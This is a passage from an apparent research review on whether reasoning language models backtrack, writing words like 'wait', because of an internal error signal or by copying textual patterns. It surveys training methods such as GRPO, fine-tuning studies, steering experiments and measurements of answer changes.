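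People who skip difficult trials in the monkey experiments say they did so because they felt uncertain, and Smith and colleagues think it simpler to explain people's and monkeys' skipping in the same way. Carruthers and Williams answer that people may work out afterwards why they skipped. In a study they cite and ran with others, adults did a skipping task modelled on the animal experiments and a task that asked for their confidence. Performance on the two was almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as others at skipping but worse at stating their confidence. Skipping and reporting thus seem to depend on partly different abilities, and a report of doubt is weak evidence about what caused a skip.

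Words a model learned by copying can still express a signal. A model might first learn "wait" from human text and write it wherever a person would. Later training could then make the model's own error signal control when it writes the word.

### Nothing in the activations is private

Hampton offers a test for whether a judgement about one's own mind uses private information. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. But a friend who asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology can estimate your chances about as well as you can.

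This test needs some adjustment for language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of network that computes its activations from the text so far and from its parameters, which training has fixed:

activations = *F*(parameters, text so far)

A model's activations depend only on its parameters and the text in its context. The random draw that selects each token affects later activations only through the token it selects. Activations from earlier tokens remain available, but anyone with the parameters can recompute them from the text. If a researcher pastes a trace into a fresh copy of the model that wrote it, with the rest of the input unchanged, the copy computes the same activations apart from rounding. The copy has no memory of writing the trace, and the original had none beyond what the text and parameters provide.

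"Private" therefore can't refer to information about the attempt that is missing from the text, but readers can differ in their parameters. Suppose that at "850 minus 34 is" in the invented train-ticket trace, the model gives 816 a probability of 60% and 826 a probability of 40%, then draws 826. A reader of the trace sees only the wrong number, but later layers and later tokens can still use activations that reflect how close the two probabilities were. A model that is better at subtraction might have given 816 a probability of 99%. It could recognize that 826 is wrong, but its own probabilities would poorly predict how often the weaker model gets such subtractions wrong.

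The 60–40 split is an example of a **self-specific cue**, since it reflects how good this model is at subtraction. Finding different cue values in two models is weak evidence that a cue is self-specific, since two models will disagree slightly about almost anything. The cue has to help predict the model's own errors beyond what can be predicted from the text and another model's reading of it. If model A's cue predicts A's errors better than B's cue does, A may simply be the better mathematician. The evidence is much stronger if B's cue also predicts B's errors better than A's cue does.

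A model can also correct itself without a self-specific cue, by reading its own trace as it would read anyone else's and noticing, for example, that 850 minus 34 isn't 826. This may well be common, so a successful correction doesn't by itself show that the model used such a cue.

### Four imagined models

Four simple models make the predictions easier to compare. All four write "wait" and reopen their reasoning, so a reader of a few traces might not be able to tell them apart.

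- The **timer** backtracks every 200 tokens.
- The **hedge reader** backtracks after words like "probably" and "I think".
- The **self-monitor** backtracks when an internal estimate of its own chance of error gets high enough.
- The **copyist** backtracks where a human writer would have been unsure.

| What changes | Timer | Hedge reader | Self-monitor | Copyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher deletes the hedging words and leaves the mathematics alone | No change | Backtracks far less | Little change | Backtracks somewhat less |
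| The problem is hard for people, but this model reliably solves it | No change | Depends on the wording | Backtracks rarely | Backtracks often |
| The problem is easy for people, but this model often fails it | No change | Depends on the wording | Backtracks often | Backtracks rarely |
| More training makes the model reliable at a task, with the wording of its traces unchanged | No change | No change | Backtracks less | No change |
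| A different model tries to predict the backtracking from the text alone | Predicts it well | Predicts it well | Misses part of it | Predicts it well |

Hwang and colleagues found that the probability of "wait" at paragraph breaks is higher in traces that end in a wrong answer. This excludes a pure timer, which would not be sensitive to whether the answer is wrong. But the finding fits the other three models about equally well, since hedging, the model's own errors and human uncertainty all tend to increase on difficult problems.

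The copyist is the hardest to distinguish from the self-monitor. To predict where a person would hesitate, it needs an internal estimate of how unsure that person would be. A probe could find this estimate, which would predict the model's errors fairly well wherever models and people struggle with the same things. Steering it would change how often the model backtracked. The copyist would therefore appear to have a signal that covaries with the quality of its reasoning and controls that reasoning. It fails the working definition because the signal affects behaviour as an estimate of a human writer's uncertainty, and its match with the model's own errors is a by-product. Only problems on which people and the model differ in ability can distinguish the two, so the second and third rows of the table are especially important.

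Whether the hedge reader is an example of the pattern explanation depends on where the hedging words come from. If the model writes "probably" because an internal signal of error is high, and then writes "wait" because it has written "probably", the signal still controls the backtracking through the text. Deleting the hedges would stop the backtracking even though a signal had started it, so an experiment would also have to establish what makes the model hedge.

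Real models are unlikely to match any one of the four. The same model could re-check every final answer out of habit, redo a subtraction because another result was almost as likely, and write "hmm" at a famous puzzle because people write it there. A surface feature and an internal signal may each raise the probability of "wait" at a single backtrack, so the explanations need not exclude each other even there. Experiments that hold surface features fixed can estimate how much of a model's backtracking still varies with its own chance of error.

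## Where backtracking comes from in training

Backtracking can enter a model at three stages of training. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and becomes a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to predict example traces, often written by a stronger model. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it trains on traces it writes itself.

### How a reward for right answers makes "wait" more common

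DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The method is "group-relative" because it compares each trace's reward with the rewards of other traces on the same problem. A trace's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four traces on the train-ticket problem, where the right answer is 612 euros, and each trace earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

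| Trace | After the first proposed answer | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes "wait" and corrects 619.50 to 612 | Right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Writes "wait", re-checks 612 and keeps it | Right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Stops at 612 | Right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Stops at 619.50 | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

Suppose the update can change only the probability *p* that the model writes "wait" after its first proposed answer, and *p* starts at 50%. A trace with advantage *A* changes the log-odds of "wait" by *A*(1 − *p*) if it contains the word and by −*Ap* if it doesn't. Traces 1 and 2 therefore raise the log-odds by 0.29 each, trace 3 lowers them by 0.29, and trace 4 raises them by 0.87. The average change is +0.29. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than a real one, *p* would rise to 57%.

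Three quarters of the net rise comes from trace 4, which doesn't contain "wait". Stopping in that trace led to a wrong answer, so the update makes stopping less probable and "wait" more probable. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, "wait" becomes more probable whenever the traces that contain it are right more often than the group as a whole.

A real update changes billions of parameters, which changes when the model writes "wait". GRPO does not determine whether the model learns to write the word in response to an internal signal or to features of the text, so backtracking learned this way is consistent with both explanations.

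Under GRPO, when all the traces in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Long Chain-of-Thought Compression via Fine-Grained Group Policy Optimization* (2026) found between 1,584 and 2,617 such cases among 3,200 training samples for each of four small models. GRPO therefore never directly penalises needless "waits" on problems that a model always solves, so a habit of re-checking easy answers could survive training.

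### A bias towards long wrong answers

The usual GRPO formula also divides each trace's contribution by the trace's length, so every token gets a push of *A* / length. If trace 4 is 200 tokens long, each token gets −1.73 / 200, or about −0.0087. If it is 2,000 tokens long, each gets a tenth of that. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours short traces among the right answers and long traces among the wrong ones. A "wait" in a long trace that ends in a wrong answer gets only a very small penalty.

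They also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems that almost all or almost none of the traces solve. If one trace in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87, compared with 0.94 without the division. Training can thus strongly reinforce everything in one lucky trace on a hard problem, including its "waits".

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions from GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with the original and corrected versions. Responses grew longer under both versions while the reward was rising. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, whereas the corrected version limited the growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The formula therefore caused some of the extra reasoning, which can be explained without an uncertainty signal.

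It is less clear how much this bias affected R1-Zero itself. Liu and colleagues report that right answers from its base model averaged 621 characters and wrong ones 1,039. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 4,965 and 8,206. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones before and after training, whereas the bias should have raised that ratio. The comparison can't rule the bias out, because it omits responses that hit the length limit and because the problems R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder.

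### Base models already write "wait"

If none of the four traces had contained "wait", the update would have had no net effect on the word's probability. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the word more common only if the model already writes it sometimes.

Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Its responses already contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. The retry was useful, but the awkward silence can only be an imitation of how people write. Base models from different developers also tend to use different phrases. Qwen2.5 models often write "double-check", for instance, while Llama models more often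 write "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the pre-training text explain this. These findings support the view that models copy the *vocabulary* of backtracking, which is consistent with both explanations.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested whether base models can do anything useful with the vocabulary. It used 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers also release versions from partway through pre-training. The researchers planted errors in chains of thought so that the reasoning led to wrong answers, added "Wait," at the end, and let the model continue. With six sets of tasks, there were 240 combinations of checkpoint and task set. The model recovered and reached the right answer at least once in 231 of them. When the chain of thought was the model's own failed attempt, it did so in 154.

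Recovering at least once is an easy standard to meet, and Essential AI counts any right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions an error. Some of the corrections also needed very little insight. For example, a checkpoint trained on only 38 billion tokens wrote "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number", which any reader of the text could have noticed. For the test of the models' own errors, the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed, so the lower figure on that test is weak evidence that the models correct text better than they monitor themselves.

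The researchers also varied the trigger on grade-school word problems. Models sometimes recovered from errors with no trigger, and did much better after "Wait, I made a mistake". Results for "Wait," alone fell in between and depended on what the model wrote next. If it pointed out an error, it was about as accurate as with "Wait, I made a mistake". Otherwise, it did little better than with no trigger. With more pre-training, the models pointed out errors more often.

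So inserting "wait" can lead a model that has had no reinforcement learning to make a useful correction. But the researchers decided when to insert the word, and every chain of thought they inserted it into was wrong. The experiment doesn't show that a base model can tell when its reasoning needs correcting.

### Learning to backtrack from bad examples

Base models differ in how readily they backtrack, and this seems to affect how much they gain from reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, started at a similarly low level. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen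 had already checked its results and backtracked before this training, while Llama had rarely done either.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on example traces that contained backtracking, checking and two other habits, before giving it the same reinforcement learning. This time it did about as well as Qwen, and it did equally well when all the examples ended in wrong answers. When the examples had empty reasoning, or filler of the same length as the real traces, it scored around 30% to 35%.

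Llama learned to backtrack from examples in which backtracking never led to a right answer, so those examples can't have shown it when backtracking works. This favours the pattern explanation of how the habit begins. Reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and checking, and weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Backtracking could have become tied to an internal signal of error during this stage.

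In Countdown, however, the model hardly needs such a signal, because its failures are visible in the text. Gandhi and colleagues quote Qwen writing "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", which anyone can check against the target. Later in training, Qwen mostly dropped such remarks and tried one combination after another until one worked. It was still abandoning failed attempts, but counting phrases would not have detected this.

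In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged the examples more systematically. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then measured the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Intact traces with right answers | 66.3% |
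| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5% |

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. For example, removing 20% of the "wait" sentences gave 62.3%, while removing 50% gave 65.9%. But it is clear enough overall that the model could learn from traces full of false arithmetic, as long as the steps were in a sensible order.

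The last row is a good example of a model using backtracking language as a mere pattern. After fine-tuning on traces with two thirds of their steps missing, the model used words like "wait" 45 times as often and wrote nine times as many tokens, but was less accurate than before. Conversely, Li and colleagues got most of the benefit of fine-tuning from traces without those words.

Shuffling is harder to interpret. It keeps every "wait" but separates it from the step that prompted it, so shuffled examples should be useless whether the model was learning to connect backtracking with a signal of error or with visible mistakes in the text. Many findings about training have this ambiguity. They can show where a habit came from and what a model needs in order to learn it, but the two explanations disagree about what triggers the habit once the model has it.

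### A direction older than the habit

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, searched model activations for the trigger of backtracking. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that base model on R1's output. GPT-4o marked where the distilled model backtracked in a set of traces. The researchers then averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each of these places, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the overall average. They did this separately for the distilled model and for the base model as it read the same traces.

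Adding the direction from the base model to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. This direction worked about as well as the distilled model's own, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (identical directions would have 1). Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning had apparently connected backtracking to something the base model already represented but didn't use to backtrack.

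Ward and colleagues could not establish what the direction represents. If it were uncertainty, their result would be close to what the signal explanation predicts. The direction doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it is probably more abstract than those words. It is also present in most of a trace, often where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several cues that work together. It might mark a tentative suggestion, or it might mark the base model's prediction that the writer is about to change course, which is what the copyist would use. Their experiments connect the direction with backtracking but not with errors, so they don't show that it varies with the quality of the reasoning, which the working definition requires.

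Random noise in the activations also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though less than the direction did. A model that monitored its own processing might well react to noise this way, but so might a model without monitoring if the noise merely spread out its next-token probabilities. The study covers one small model, which learned to backtrack by imitating R1 rather than through its own reinforcement learning.

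### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that pre-training gives a model most of its reasoning skills, including backtracking, and that later training mainly teaches it when to use them.

To test this, they used activations to sort the sentences in reasoning traces into a limited number of kinds, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a steering direction that leads the base model to write that kind of sentence. The base model then solved problems while a reasoning model processed the same text, and the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add and when.

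On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, steering raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 37.8% to 63.4%. The distilled reasoning model scored 83.4%, so steering closed 56% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues report that it closed up to 91% across two test sets while steering only 12% of tokens, but some of the gaps were small. For one pair of models with 32 billion parameters, steering closed 82% of the gap on GSM8K, which was 1.8 points out of 2.2. The method may also have passed on some knowledge of how to reason, because the researchers trained the directions to reproduce the reasoning model's sentences and added a further direction that captured its general style.

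Even if later training mostly teaches timing, the model could base that timing on an internal signal or on features of the text. The reasoning model picked useful moments while reading what *another* model had written, which is slight evidence that it uses the text, since good timing doesn't seem to require access to the writer's own activations. In the Llama pair, however, the reader was derived from the writer and probably has difficulty with many of the same things.

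### One opening word

Whether a model backtracks can depend on the first word of its trace. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) controlled that word in small models distilled from R1. When the trace began with "Okay" or "Alright", the models wrote much longer responses with more backtracking and checking, and did better on maths problems. When it began with "To", they tended to reason straight through to an answer. DeepSeek had trained these models on a mixture of R1's traces, which backtrack, and answers from its V3 model, which mostly don't. The first word seems to determine which of the two the model imitates.

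By default, the models often used the less effective way of reasoning. On questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?", they tended to reason straight through, although starting with "Okay" improved their performance by up to 60%. When asked for the capital of a country, they tended to reason at length, although short reasoning worked better.

This is strong evidence for the pattern explanation of how these models choose between the two modes. If they chose according to their own chance of error, they should have backtracked more on the unusual arithmetic than on the capitals. It is weaker evidence about individual backtracks, because the opening word might set how readily the model backtracks overall while a signal of error still influences which steps it reopens.

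Nguyen and colleagues blame the training examples, which show the path a writer took but not why. In a simpler experiment, they trained small models to follow forking chains of variables, using examples that showed only the successful branch. The models became very confident at the forks, even when they chose the wrong branch. Fine-tuning of this kind could therefore weaken the uncertainty signal that backtracking would need.

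### The words come before the skill

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tracked how often a model used backtracking phrases during supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths traces from a larger Qwen model and tested it on programming problems during training. The last two columns of the table give the number of phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "try again" per 1,000 tokens.

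| Training step | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Phrases in right traces | Phrases in wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 765 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 14.8% | 14,600 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 37.4% | 22,100 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| 80 | 43.3% | 18,200 | 7.3 | 18.7 |
| 160 | 48.3% | 15,700 | 11.7 | 10.6 |
| 640 | 55.1% | 12,500 | 8.2 | 10.4 |

At step 40, the model used these phrases constantly, in both correct and incorrect traces, and was no more accurate than before training. After that, accuracy rose while the phrases became less frequent and the traces shorter. The early burst looks like copying, and the later decline suggests that the model became more selective.

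At step 80 the phrases were more than twice as frequent in wrong traces as in right ones, as one would expect if the model were responding to a signal that something was wrong. The difference had disappeared by step 160 and was small at the end. This is only limited evidence against such a signal, because successful backtracking turns wrong traces into right ones, so more of a model's backtracking will appear in right traces as it gets better at it.

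Smaller models may never get past the copying. After the same training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters found the correct candidates for a number theory problem early on, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the token limit. Ren and colleagues also compared how well the two models predicted the training traces. The larger model's advantage was especially clear on words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", so it was better at predicting when the reasoning would change direction. But another model wrote those traces, and a model can predict where another will write "wait" without being able to detect when its own reasoning has gone wrong.

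## Whether backtracking changes answers and improves them

A model that learned to write "wait" by copying might still benefit from writing it. The evidence looks contradictory, partly because researchers measure backtracking in three ways. Some count phrases such as "wait", some have a judge decide whether the model changed its strategy, and some compare the answers that a trace proposes. Variations on the invented train-ticket trace show how these measures can disagree.

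| What the model does | Phrase found | Strategy changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "Wait, 850 minus 34 is 816" and replaces 619.50 with 612 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Makes the same correction without "wait" | No | No | Yes |
| Writes "wait", repeats the sum and keeps 612 | Yes | No | No |
| Writes "wait" and switches to the price of one ticket before reaching any answer | Yes | Yes | No |

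The strategy column follows the annotation instructions from *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. In that paper, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told their human annotators to ignore small arithmetic fixes.

### What phrase counts miss

Phrase lists vary widely. The English list in *The First Impression Problem* (2025) contains only "Wait" and "But", while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's has 13 families of phrases, from "hold on" to "off-by-one".

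Counting backtracking phrases, even with a good list, mostly measures style. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions, using traces from Kimi K3. Only 11% of the Kimi K3 traces contained a backtracking phrase. Before fine-tuning, all of Qwen3-8B's traces contained one, and 1.2% of its predictions were right. Afterwards, 13% of its traces contained one, and 31.0% of its predictions were right. The model had both learned some chemistry and adopted Kimi K3's style. When the researchers asked it to consider alternatives, it used the phrases 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate.

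Changes of strategy are closer than changed answers to what people mean by rethinking, but judging them is less objective. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's validation, pairs of human annotators agreed on only 70% of 20 traces. GPT-4o, which judged the full data set, matched the human majority on 90% of the same traces. Changed answers are easier to verify, but counting them misses everything a model reconsiders before it proposes its first answer.

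### A million traces, mostly from a small model

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro carried out the largest study of judged changes of strategy. They trained models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. Every 50 training steps, the current version of the model attempted each test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which are settings for how randomly it draws tokens. This produced over a million traces. If a trace contained a phrase from the list, GPT-4o judged whether the model had also substantially revised its plan.

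Such "shifts" occurred in 6.31% of all traces. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which produced 723,200 of the traces, was correct in 2.57% of its traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro concluded that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference, not a mechanism for self-correction.

The pooled comparison is misleading, however, because the three tasks differ so much in difficulty and in how often shifts occur.

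| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | about 45,800 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | about 8,500 | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | about 1,000 | 20.1% | 9.6% |

About 83% of the shifted traces come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves, with or without a shift. If shifted traces were exactly as accurate as the others on the same task, their pooled accuracy would still be only 5.2%, against 16.4% for the rest. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points in the pooled gap.

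Within mathematics, the 18-point gap is still large, but partly because shifts are more common on harder problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the gap shrank to 8.3 points. The same control reduced it from 37.9 to 8.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17.6 to 5.3 points for Llama 3.1-8B. On crosswords, the small model was more accurate when it shifted, but after the control the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

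On mathematics, then, attempts that contain a shift are less likely to be correct than other attempts at the same problem. This doesn't mean that shifts do harm, because a model that reconsiders when an attempt is going badly will shift mostly in attempts that were likely to fail anyway.

### Short traces and a strict detector

These results may not carry over to models that reason at length. The models could write at most 750 tokens on mathematics, which left little room to recover from a false start. The detector also required both a listed phrase and a substantial revision, counted doubtful cases as no shift, and read at most 4,096 characters of each trace.

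d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. About 5% of its traces contained a shift, and it was right in 20% of those and 54% of the others. But those are strikingly low scores for R1. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues report that R1 solved 96.3% of 1,000 MATH problems, in traces that averaged 90 paragraphs. The first study gave R1 the same kind of prompt as the small models, including the instruction to stay within 750 tokens, so it probably didn't observe R1's normal reasoning.

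d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for "aha moments" in a stricter sense. Earlier versions of the model had to have mostly failed the problem and seldom shifted on it, and the current version had to be right more often in traces with a shift than overall. At a temperature of 0.7, at most 92 of 16,000 combinations of maths problem and model version qualified. Even these are doubtful. In each of the five maths examples they print, only one trace in eight contained a shift, and it was also the only right one. In one of them, the model calculated an angle of −40 degrees, noted that an angle should be positive, and answered 40.

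### Uncertainty and a forced second attempt

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found no consistent relationship between shifts and a trace's average entropy, although shifts should be more common in high-entropy traces if they are a response to uncertainty. When entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a shift doubled on crosswords, rose by about a fifth on Rush Hour, and fell by about 40% on mathematics. Shifts didn't become helpful under uncertainty either. In the fifth of maths traces with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without, compared with 22.9 points less accurate in the rest.

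This is evidence against the simplest version of the signal explanation, in which uncertainty about the next token makes a model backtrack on any task. It is weaker evidence against other signals, because an average over a whole trace can't show what happened just before a shift, and entropy includes uncertainty about wording.

In a further experiment, the researchers let each model answer and then queried it again with the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The researchers also report how many wrong answers each model corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

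| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model corrected wrong answers at the same rate as it changed right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell.

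Forced reconsideration also differs from a spontaneous shift because it gives the model a second attempt with its own allowance of tokens, whereas a spontaneous shift has to fit into the tokens left in the first attempt. Every sentence the researchers tried was an instruction to reconsider, so there is no neutral second attempt for comparison. The experiment shows that small models can often do better on a second attempt, but it doesn't show that the word "wait" causes the improvement.

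The gain was 15.4 points in the fifth of first attempts with the highest entropy and 5.8 points in the rest. But the high-entropy attempts also had more errors to correct. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy no longer predicted the accuracy of the second answer, though it did in a smaller test with three other reconsideration sentences. So it is unclear whether entropy is a good guide to when a model should reconsider.

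### What happens after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured answer changes in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The researchers collected 3,427 traces per model on five sets of maths problems and used another language model to find every line that stated a candidate answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of the candidates in a sample.

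They then compared each candidate answer with the next. The answer stayed the same over 90% of the time, and this pattern held for every model and problem set. For most models, a right answer replaced a wrong one less than 2% of the time. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how useful re-checking is, because most first answers are already right. Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. This cut token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector may have stopped some traces too early, which would exaggerate the loss. Still, when a model is nearly always right, correcting a few answers can remove a large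 share of its errors.

Training seems to do little for these late corrections. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the accuracy added by the text after them grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Fine-tuning on examples of successful correction didn't help either. Llama 3.1-8B replaced a wrong answer with a right one about 5% of the time, whether all of its training examples contained such a correction or none did.

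But backtracking can also improve first answers. If a model corrects 850 minus 34 from 826 to 816 before it works out the discount, its first proposed answer will be 612, and Kang and colleagues' method will count it as correct on the first try. Their results are about re-checking finished answers and provide little evidence about backtracking before the first answer.

Chen and colleagues found even less correction after the first answer. R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to correct, cut off each trace after the answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of them. The models could evidently correct many of these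 errors but didn't do so unprompted. The experiment included only wrong answers, so it didn't measure how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong. The newer MiniMax-M2 monitored itself more effectively, so the older models' age may partly explain why they made almost no real corrections.

### Steps that affect the answer

A re-check that confirms an answer could still have an effect, for example by protecting the model from an earlier mistake. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this step by step. They slightly altered the numbers in one step of a trace, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the preceding text intact and once with its numbers altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes:

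score = ½ × (|change with intact text| + |change with altered text|)

Suppose altering a check lowers the probability of the answer 612 from 96% to 95% when the earlier text is sound, and from 60% to 20% when it contains errors. The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.2. The check is redundant when the earlier text is sound but valuable when it contains errors.

Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super. Some decorative steps were self-checks. In these cases, when the researchers put errors into the earlier text but left a correct check in place, the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. Steering the model towards using the check corrected up to about 51% of these answers, which suggests that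 in those cases the model could use the check but did not do so by default.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, reached a more favourable conclusion about backtracking by letting the model carry on. They took a sentence from a trace and generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they kept those in which the model had written something with a different meaning in its place. They then measured how far apart the final answers of the two groups were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

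importance = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the share of continuations that reach a given answer without the sentence, *q* is the share that reach it with the sentence, and the sum runs over all answers.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The trace first works toward 20, counting four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. Suppose 40% of continuations reach 19 without a certain sentence and 90% with it, and the rest reach 20. The sentence's importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. A sentence that lowered the share of right answers from 60% to 10% would get the same score, so a high score doesn't show that a sentence improved the answers.

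By this measure, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, had a larger effect than calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately, as Zhao and colleagues did, calculations had the largest effect. This helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. A sentence like "Wait, maybe I should convert the number directly" hardly affects the answer a model would give immediately, but it can change all the reasoning that follows. Zhao and colleagues' method also works by altering numbers, so it suits calculations better than sentences like that one.

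Bogdan and colleagues' main results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, tested on 10 problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They also left out sentences written after the answer had settled, which make up much of what Kang and colleagues counted. Together, the studies suggest that backtracking has more influence while the answer is still open than after the model has proposed one.

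### Adding "wait" and taking it away

If the word "wait" itself improves answers, adding it should raise accuracy and removing it should lower accuracy. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tried adding it in *s1* (2025), with a method they call budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the method blocks the ending and appends "Wait", so the model continues. This raised the accuracy of their 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

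*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes the opposite intervention, which prevents models from writing 15 words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The researchers chose frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME problems. They report more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance.

The budget forcing and suppression results can both be true. Budget forcing makes a model keep reasoning when it would have stopped, and any word that kept it going might have the same effect. Suppression removes backtracking words, but a model can reconsider a step without them. So these words seem to be neither uniquely effective nor necessary. Neither intervention tests whether models choose good moments to backtrack, because budget forcing makes that choice for the model and suppression removes the words that usually signal it.

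### Changing answers without words

Latent reasoning models don't write down their intermediate steps, so they can't be copying the word "wait" in them. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same layers 30 times. The researchers read off the model's preferred answer after each pass on 260 four-option questions.

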